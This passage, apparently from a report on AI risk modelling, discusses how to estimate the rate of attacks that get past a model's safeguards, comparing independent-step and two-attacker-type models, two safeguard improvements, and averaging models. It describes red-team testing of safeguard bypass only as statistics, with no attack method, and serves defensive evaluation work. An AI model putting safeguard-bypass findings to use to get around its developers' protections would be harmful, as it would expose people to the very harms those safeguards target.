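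Another option is to measure several steps together. If testers drawn from the same mix of people attempted the whole attack with the safeguards switched on, they would observe the combined rate of 0.0037 directly, and analysts would not need to model the link between the steps. This would take many trials. In 1,000 attempts, an analyst would expect about four successes if the steps are linked as in the example and one if they are independent, which is too small a difference to tell the two cases apart. In 10,000 attempts, the expected numbers are 37 and 10. Developers could run that many trials with AI agents but not with human testers.

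The participants also moved towards agreeing that the field will need several models. Different decisions call for different models. Deciding whether a system has crossed a limit requires accuracy near that limit, while choosing a safeguard requires an accurate account of what causes the harm. Comparing several models of the same risk can also show which assumptions matter.

In the running example, suppose the developer can make only one of two improvements. Measure A would stop all bypasses by unskilled attackers, and measure B would cut the bypass rate of skilled attackers from 32 to 20 percent.

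| Billion-dollar attacks per year | No change | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with independent steps | 0.002 | 0.0013 | 0.0015 |
| Model with two kinds of attacker | 0.0074 | 0.0070 | 0.0048 |

Measure A is better under the first model because it lowers the average bypass rate further, but B is much better under the second. The developer now knows that its choice depends on how skill varies among attackers, and can study that before spending the money. If the same measure had been better under both models, the developer could have gone ahead without settling which total was right. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such agreement may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of any single estimate.

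Weather forecasters go further and average their models, giving more weight to those that have predicted best. AI risk modellers cannot yet do this for catastrophes, because they have no outcomes to score the models against. They also need to check which assumptions the models share. Both rows of the table assume 200 attempts a year and a 1 percent chance that a successful attack does a billion dollars of harm. If either number is wrong, both models' estimates are off by the same factor, and using it in both models is not evidence that it is right.
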